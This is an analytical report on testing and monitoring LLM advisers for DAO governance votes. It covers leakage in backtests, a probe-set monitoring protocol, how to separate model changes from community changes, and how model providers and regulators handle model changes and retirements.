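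Extra filters can remove some of this. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a date filter, date limits on data tools, a block on websites that publish the answers, and an LLM that looks for later content. But search engines rank old pages using today's knowledge, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Their search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned results about US politics, although the date had no strong link to politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

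DAO-AI's market tool collects prices from three days before to three days after a vote. A backtest has to remove the prices from after the vote on the proposal under test, because no voter had them.

Some researchers avoid leakage by training models only on text from before the test period. *DatedGPT* (2026) used such models to predict share returns from headlines. The models had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20, compared with 3.65 for a version trained on later text. A DAO can't use this method to test a commercial model, because it can't retrain the model.

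### Tests that start before the outcome exists

Paleka and colleagues call such prospective tests the gold standard. They warn against relying on a model's stated cutoff, because companies publish it as guidance for users, not as a guarantee. The model's release date is safer, and Zhu and colleagues use it as the boundary in their tests of event prediction.

Outsiders also need proof that the forecast came before the outcome. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) built a system that provides this proof for prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. Before a deadline, each AI agent publishes a hash, a short code calculated from its forecasts and a secret random number. After the deadline, the agent reveals both, and a smart contract recalculates the hash to confirm that nothing has changed. The secret number would be essential for DAO votes because,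 without it, anyone could calculate the hashes for "yes" and "no" and see which one matched the published hash.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had not published live results by April 2026, but they describe a related project, Prediction Arena, in which six LLMs traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged only 1.1%. The large gap between the two markets suggests that the results depended on trading conditions as well as forecast quality.

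In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured the forecasts themselves. Starting on 14 September 2026, they saved the results that four search services returned every two days for 150 open prediction-market questions. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the saved pages to several LLMs. Their rules allow a model to be tested only on questions that opened after its release, so that its training data doesn't contain the outcomes. All the LLMs were less accurate than the market on the 144 questions with usable results. When the team repeated the searches later with date filters, the outcome was nearly explicit in the results for up to 92% of the questions.

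Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between models. Replacing a DAO's search tool could therefore change the advice it gets as much as replacing the model would.

Live tests can also show a trend if researchers repeat them as new models come out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a projection from ForecastBench, a benchmark of unresolved questions, that LLMs would match the best human forecasters around late 2026. The 95% interval runs from December 2025 to January 2028, and the projection assumes scores keep improving at a constant rate.

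These evaluations cover public events. No comparable prospective test of an AI adviser on DAO votes appears to exist.

### A protocol for one DAO

A DAO with about 60 decisions a year, like PowerDAO, could start with a probe set, a fixed set of inputs that it sends to the service every day to see whether the answers change. The set might contain 30 old proposals and 10 invented ones that the DAO never publishes. Old votes may end up in the training data of later models, but the invented proposals can't. At least half of the 40 should be close calls, because those are the recommendations that a small change in the model is most likely to alter.

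The DAO stores each case with every document and price the AI received, so new search results can't change the answer. It also runs a few extra cases with live search to check whether the tools have changed.

Each new proposal then goes through five steps:

1. When the final text is ready, the DAO saves it along with the forum discussion and all other inputs.
2. It runs the saved inputs through the current model and through the version it tested at the start, several times each.
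3. It publishes a hash of the recommendations before voting opens.
4. A random draw decides whether members see the current model's advice.
5. After the vote, the DAO reveals the recommendations and compares them with the result.

The DAO should publish only one hash per proposal from a known account. Otherwise, someone could publish one for "yes" and another for "no", then reveal only the one that matched.

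Every report should include a simple baseline, such as a rule that approves every proposal. Suppose the AI's agreement with the DAO's decisions falls from 67% to 60% while the baseline's falls from 69% to 62%. The DAO is rejecting more proposals, but the gap between the AI and the baseline is still two percentage points.

The DAO should also report agreement by proposal type and separately for contested votes. In Capponi and colleagues' sample, 13.9% of proposals were funding requests and 4.6% were contested. At 60 votes a year, that is about eight funding requests and three contested votes. Meaningful percentages would require several years of data, or data from several DAOs, but someone can read all three contested cases in an afternoon.

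Capponi and colleagues used an LLM to sort proposals into categories. If a DAO does the same, an update to that LLM could look like a change in the mix of proposals. Having a person sort proposals by written rules is safer.

Finally, the DAO needs a log of every request, with the date and time, the model name, the settings, the full prompt, the version of each tool and the raw answer. If agreement drops in the week a developer shortened the prompt, the DAO can find that change in the log and investigate it first.

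### Studies and monitors need different rules

A longitudinal study and a live monitor can use the same data. The study measures how the advice and the decisions change over time. Its researchers should publish their measures and end date in advance, then keep the protocol fixed for years. If they changed the definition of a match after a bad quarter, the earlier and later scores would not be comparable.

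The monitor is meant to protect the next decision. It needs alarm limits that account for repeated checking, a named owner who receives the alarms, and a response that members have already agreed on. It can also change with the DAO, for instance by adding probe cases when a new type of proposal appears. The study can report those new cases separately.

Live monitoring conflicts with the longitudinal study if an alarm leads the DAO to switch back to an older model, because the study would then lack data on how the newer one would have performed. The DAO can avoid this by continuing to send new proposals to the newer model without showing members its answers.

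### How much of a decline comes from the model?

Suppose an adviser agreed with a DAO on 67% of decisions at the start, but on only 52% two years later, after the DAO had switched to a new model. Suppose the DAO also kept running the old model on the new proposals, and it agreed with 60% of those decisions.

The old model did not change, so its 7-point drop from 67% to 60% is due to the change in the community. The new model scores 8 points below the old one on the new proposals, and that gap is due to the change in model.

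The same 15 points can split differently if the analyst changes the model first and the community second. This order requires a fourth result, the new model's agreement on the old proposals. If it is 63%, the model accounts for only 4 points (67% to 63%) and the community for 11 (63% to 52%).

Both calculations are correct. They differ because the performance gap between the two models depends on the type of proposal. In the invented figures below, both models do equally well on routine changes, but the new one does worse on grants, which have grown from 25% to 50% of proposals.

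| | Routine changes | Grants | Old proposals (25% grants) | New proposals (50% grants) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 74% | 46% | 67% | 60% |
| New model | 74% | 30% | 63% | 52% |

The new model is 16 points worse on grants. This lowers the overall score by 4 points when grants are a quarter of all proposals and by 8 points when they are half. An analyst could average the two orders and assign 6 points to the model and 9 to the community, but the average would hide the problem with grants. A DAO deciding whether to restore the old model should use the 8-point figure, because that is the difference on the proposals it now receives.

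Leakage can distort this comparison. The new model's training data may include the old votes, so its 63% could be too high. If the true figure is 59%, the model accounts for 8 points in either order. The old model's 67% may also be too high if it comes from a backtest. Some of the 7 points that seem to come from the community would then actually come from losing leaked information.

A control model can help distinguish leakage from a change in the community. Zhang and Stadie use a similar crossed design to measure leakage, comparing a target model and a control on questions from before and after a given date. For the DAO, a model released before any of the votes would be a suitable control. If its agreement also falls by about 7 points, the community has probably changed. If its agreement stays level, leakage becomes the more likely explanation.

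The control has to resemble the model under test. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as a control, their leakage estimate for one model rose to 0.055, although they had found no significant leakage with a better-matched control.

The DAO also has to keep everything else the same. If it changed the prompt or search tool when it switched models, the 8-point decline reflects all of those changes together. Tao and colleagues avoid this problem by changing one component at a time. Members may also have copied some of the new model's advice, which would make its 52% too high and the measured decline too small, so the comparison should use votes on which the DAO withheld the advice.

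If the provider has retired the old model by the time the new proposals arrive, the DAO can't measure the 60%. It could still test the new model on the old proposals, but that wouldn't show how much better the old model would do today. Running the old model on each new proposal as it arrives is safer than waiting. Even then, a year's results would be imprecise, since 8 percentage points on 60 votes is only about five decisions.

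### Outcomes that take years

A vote closes within days, but the value of a grant may not be clear for months or years. Capponi and colleagues measured price changes over the three days after a vote. These are available quickly, but they reflect how traders reacted, not whether a project delivered.

When a DAO approves a grant, it can also decide how it will judge that grant later. For the tool that warns borrowers about low collateral, reviewers could check after three months whether it works, after a year how many borrowers avoided a forced sale, and after two years whether the benefits exceeded the cost.

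Reviewers should compare grants of the same age. After six months, the only grants with a final result are those that finished or failed early, and these may not be typical. Paleka and colleagues found a related problem in a set of forecasting questions, at least 3.8% of which had resolved early. One was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Anyone who learns that it was settled by early 2024 can infer that the answer is yes.

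By the time two-year results arrive, the provider will probably have replaced the model several times. The results can still show whether taking AI advice was worthwhile, but they are weak evidence about the current model. Running that model on the old proposals wouldn't fully solve this, because its training data may include the grants' outcomes.

The random draw in step 4 also provides a control group for judging whether the advice helped. Withholding the advice on a quarter of proposals would add about 15 decisions a year to this group. The draw should come after the AI makes its recommendation, so that nobody can steer easy cases into one group. Separate draws for grants and routine changes would keep the mix of proposals similar in both groups.

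Members may still ask a chatbot for advice on their own, which would make the two groups more alike and the adviser's effect look smaller than it is. The DAO might also exempt emergencies, where withholding a warning could do harm, but the results would then not apply to them. Fifteen decisions a year are too few for firm conclusions about quality, so several DAOs would need to run the same protocol and pool their results.

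### Responding to an alarm

The owner should first repeat the test with both the current and the old model. If the current model's answers to the probe set have changed and the log shows no change in the DAO's own software, the service is the likely cause. The quickest response is to restore the earlier version, if the provider still offers it. In the example above, this would raise agreement from 52% to 60%, but not to the original 67%, because the community has changed too.

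The owner should also recheck any open proposal that the AI has scored since the last normal probe result. With daily probes and 60 proposals a year, there will usually be at most one.

If the probe answers are stable but agreement on new votes has fallen, restoring an old version won't help. The DAO could give the AI more recent rules and documents, or stop using it for some types of proposal. In the example, both models match fewer than half of the grant decisions, so the DAO could return those decisions to its members and keep the AI for routine changes, where agreement is still 74%.

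After an alarm, an AI that casts votes could abstain until someone has found the cause. But if its tokens normally count towards the quorum, its absence could make a proposal fail, so the DAO should decide in advance how to handle this. Members who usually rely on the AI may also need a longer voting period to read the proposals themselves. In a fully automated DAO like the one Jansen and Verdot sketch, the safeguard would have to be in the code. For example, while an alarm is active, the software could hold all payments until a person signs them.

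A warning after the vote can still be useful because many DAOs have a timelock, a waiting period between approval and execution. Cai and colleagues built a checker that uses only information available at submission to simulate what a proposal's code will do, then checks whether the proposal's description justifies each action. In their tests, it caught 98.3% of mismatches, and 81.7% of its warnings were correct. A timelock gives members time to examine such a warning, but they can stop the proposal only if the DAO's rules allow someone to cancel it.

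Some alarms will be false, and members may start to ignore alarms if each one suspends the adviser for a week. The DAO could first label the advice as unverified, then withdraw it only if a repeat test confirms the change.

### What it would cost

Running the models costs little. If a provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, sending 40 probe cases three times a day costs about $660 a year. That covers 43,800 requests, each with 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. Running 60 new proposals through two models five times each, with 30,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per run, adds about $40. If the models reason at length and produce ten times as much output, the total rises from about $700 to about $2,700.

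An adviser that updates its recommendation as the forum debate develops would use more input tokens, because it has to read new material each time. Tao and colleagues found that an LLM that kept notes did about as well as one that reread all the evidence, while using half as many input tokens.

Staff time costs much more. If an owner spends three hours a week on the monitor and two reviewers each spend an hour on every proposal, they would work a total of 276 hours a year. At $75 an hour, that is $20,700. Building the software might add $7,500 in the first year.

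For a DAO that awards $100,000 in grants a year, this would be more than a fifth of the budget. The DAO could save money by running the full probe set once a week, but it might miss a change that lasts only a few days, like those Vasilyev observed in Claude. Small DAOs that use the same model could share one probe set and one owner, since a service change is likely to affect all of them, but each would still have to track its own votes.

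## What must model providers and regulators supply?

Under the protocol, a DAO like PowerDAO keeps running the originally tested model on new proposals so that it can distinguish changes in the model from changes in the community. This works only while the provider still offers that model. The DAO can save its own proposals, prompts and votes, but it depends on the provider for stable, dated model versions, notice of changes, log probabilities and access to retired models.

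Most of the commercial models tested on DAO votes will soon be unavailable. OpenAI lists shutdown dates of 11 December 2026 for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. DAO-AI uses GPT-4o mini, and the models probably used in Jansen and Verdot's PowerDAO backtest are all among these four. After mid-January 2027, outsiders will probably be unable to repeat either backtest through OpenAI's standard API.

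### What the three companies promise

OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations* all describe how a model is retired, but their commitments differ.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice for standard models | 6 months | 60 days | "Advance notice", no minimum |
| Requests after retirement | Standard API rejects them | Fail | Endpoint is switched off |
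| Example from 2026 | GPT-5: notice 11 June, shutdown 11 December | Claude Opus 4.1: notice 5 June, retired 5 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash: replaced 8 October, eight weeks after release |

Anthropic followed the stated policy when it retired Claude Opus 4.1, for example, giving 61 days' notice and waiting until one year after the date in the model's name. PowerDAO would make about ten decisions during such a notice period. It would have time to run a replacement on all the old proposals, but ten new votes would provide very little evidence of how well the replacement agrees with the current members.

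By contrast, Google now automatically sends requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to its release log. The log has no earlier warning, although Google may have emailed users. For a monitored adviser, a failed request would be safer, because the developer would notice the error at once. A rerouted request still returns a plausible recommendation, but from a model that the DAO never tested.

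Providers don't always keep to their stated minimum notice periods either. OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o mini on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. That is its minimum for specialized variants, such as chat versions, and OpenAI doesn't explain why it used that minimum for this model, though its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. Google promises at least two weeks' notice for preview models, but it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview 11 days after announcing the shutdown on 26 February 2026.

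Users of moving names need to know when the underlying model changes, as well as when the name is withdrawn. Google promises two weeks' notice of such a change. Anthropic's *Models overview* stated in 2025 that its moving names typically switched within a week of a new release. OpenAI's retirement policy sets no notice period for changes to the model behind a name. A copy of its API reference hosted by Apidog tells developers to expect different behaviour between dated versions, and to use fixed versions and run their own tests.

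Even with a long notice period, a DAO can prepare for the wrong model. A table in a user's forum post, *Clarification needed* (2026), lists GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5. OpenAI's current list recommends GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A DAO that began testing GPT-5.5 in June would have to decide whether to start again.

### Access after retirement

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights long term and hopes to make past models available again, but gives no date. After a shutdown, OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated computing capacity through its sales team, but a small DAO may not be able to afford it.

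An evaluator needs much less than permanent public access to a retired model. The protocol for PowerDAO sends the old model only about 300 requests a year. A provider could collect such requests from many evaluators, load the retired model once a quarter and process them together. The delay wouldn't leak the outcomes to the model, provided that its weights predate the votes and the DAO saved the inputs before voting opened. None of the three companies has promised to do this.

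Claude models may remain available on other companies' platforms for a while after Anthropic retires them, because Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* stated that models with the same snapshot date are identical on all platforms and "do not change". The software and chips that run them can still differ, so evaluators should compare the two services while both are available before switching.

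Providers can close a model to new users while existing users keep access. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes a block on new access that starts one month before a model's retirement. In September 2026, Google restricted the 2.5 models on its separate Gemini API to people who had already used them. An independent auditor without an existing account might therefore be unable to check a DAO's AI adviser even though the DAO can still use it.

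### Measurements that providers can block

Log probabilities made hourly monitoring possible for 14 cents a year, but most services don't return them. Providers have a legitimate reason for caution, because Chauvin and colleagues cite researchers who used log probabilities to reconstruct prompts and extract parts of commercial models, including an entire layer of weights. Chauvin and colleagues still want more services to offer log probabilities, especially for open-weight models, where the weights are already public.

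The text-only method needs a very low temperature, but Google has deprecated the temperature setting, and Anthropic now rejects any non-default value on Claude 4.7 and later models. Without control over temperature, an outsider needs many more requests to detect a small change.

A provider could instead run log-probability tracking itself, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest for internal tests, and publish a daily result for each dated version. The raw log probabilities would stay private, but users would have to trust the provider's measurements, so outside checks would still be useful.

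### What open weights solve

A DAO that downloads a model's weights can keep them after every company stops offering the model. It can also publish a hash of the file so others can confirm that they are testing the same weights. A DAO could preserve only two of the seven models in the larger PowerDAO comparison this way, because only those two have open weights.

If the DAO hires a host to run the model, the host still controls the hardware, the software and any compression or system prompt. The downloaded file lets the DAO check the host's answers or move to another host, but it doesn't guarantee that the host serves the file unchanged.

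The DAO could use a commercial model for advice and run an open model on a rented machine as a long-term control for changes in the community. Once the commercial model is retired, though, the DAO can't use the control to learn how that model would have judged the same proposals.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its main monitoring duty on whoever develops a high-risk AI system and puts it on the market. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 26 requires organizations that use the system to monitor it according to the developer's instructions and pass on relevant information.

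Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, and a new one after any "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the developer specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

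A hiring tool may use a commercial LLM that its provider replaces without notice. If the new model makes the tool less accurate than the Act requires, the change could be a substantial modification, because the definition doesn't depend on who made the change. But the tool's developer has to discover the change first. Article 25 requires the developer and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. It doesn't set a notice period for model changes.

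Article 53 separately requires providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on them, with an exception for many open-source models. This duty also helps developers of systems that aren't high-risk. The documentation covers what a model can do and how to integrate it, so it could easily stay unchanged during an intermittent routing fault.

The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that the amendments delayed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for listed uses such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in regulated products.

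A DAO's voting adviser would probably not be high-risk under the Act. The high-risk list includes systems intended to influence how people vote in elections or referendums, but a token vote on a software grant is hard to equate with either. An adviser built to decide contributors' pay or dismissal might fall under the employment category. For an ordinary adviser, the most relevant help is the documentation under Article 53, which would go to the adviser's developer, not to the members.

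### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more specific procedure for AI in medical devices. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. In its guidance, the FDA asks for three parts: the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits.

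The maker of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would state which data the maker will use and how accurate the updated software must be. If the FDA authorizes the plan and the update meets that standard, the maker can release the update without a new application. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

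The manufacturer remains responsible for detecting problems. An unannounced change by an LLM supplier would normally fall outside the plan. But since February 2026, the FDA's quality regulation has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. Where applicable, that standard requires a written agreement that suppliers will notify the manufacturer before making changes that affect whether their product meets the agreed requirements. This is close to the notice that a DAO needs, but it depends on a contract and wouldn't reveal faults the supplier hasn't noticed.

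FDA rules don't apply to a DAO's grant adviser, but the DAO could adopt the same idea. Members could vote in advance to let the developer switch models if no more than 5 of the 102 old recommendations change. A larger change would need a new vote. They would also have to decide what happens if the provider retires the old model before they agree on a replacement.

### Voluntary guidance from NIST

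The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organizations to monitor AI systems and their components in use, including pre-trained models from other companies. It also recommends a plan for handling incidents and changes after deployment.

A DAO could adopt this framework today, since it covers any kind of AI system. But it is voluntary and sets no numerical limit that would trigger a new assessment. It also doesn't require model providers to announce changes, so an organization that follows it would catch an unannounced change only if its own tests were sensitive enough.

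### What a change notice should contain

Providers have good reasons to change a service quickly. If users find a way around a model's safeguards, announcing the fix two weeks ahead would give attackers two weeks to exploit the weakness. A bug that produces wrong answers also needs immediate repair. Old models occupy computing capacity, which is Anthropic's stated reason for retiring them. In an email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI gives reliability and a simpler choice of models as reasons for its 2026 shutdowns.

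These reasons justify changing a model quickly more than they justify doing so without notice. A provider can announce a security fix once it is in place, without explaining how the attack worked. Switching to a compressed model to save money is less urgent, so the provider could tell users beforehand.

Users need the notice to decide whether their tests still apply. In *Feature Request*, a forum user asked OpenAI for a dated version of the GPT-5 chat model whose behaviour wouldn't change after researchers had published results. The user would let the system prompt stay private as long as it was fixed, so notice doesn't have to expose trade secrets.

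A minimal notice could contain:

- the exact model names and platforms affected
- when the change began, and what share of requests it affects during a gradual release
- whether the provider changed the weights, the system prompt, the routing or the serving software
- how many answers changed on a fixed test set, compared with two runs of the old service
- whether the old version is still available, until when, and what will happen to requests for it

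For a hypothetical model, the notice might state that all requests have used new weights since 14:00 on 3 March. It could also report that 6% of the answers to 500 fixed questions changed, compared with 2% between two runs of the old version, and that the old version remains available under a separate name until 3 September. A DAO could read this in a minute and know that it should rerun its own cases.

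It is difficult to decide which changes deserve a notice. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, including changes to infrastructure. But a large provider may adjust its servers every day, and users would soon ignore frequent notices about harmless adjustments. A threshold based on measured changes in the model's answers would be more useful than an engineer's guess about what matters. An engineer probably wouldn't have thought the routine traffic change that worsened Anthropic's routing error in August 2025 was worth announcing beforehand.

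Providers should also publish notices in a form that software can read. OpenAI already includes an optional shutdown date in the model information that its API returns. A similar field for the last known change would let a DAO's software run the probe set automatically before the next recommendation. At the prices assumed for the monitoring protocol, one run of the 40 probe cases costs about 60 cents, so the DAO could afford a run after every notice, even if notices were frequent. It would still need its daily probes, because a provider can't announce a change that it hasn't detected.
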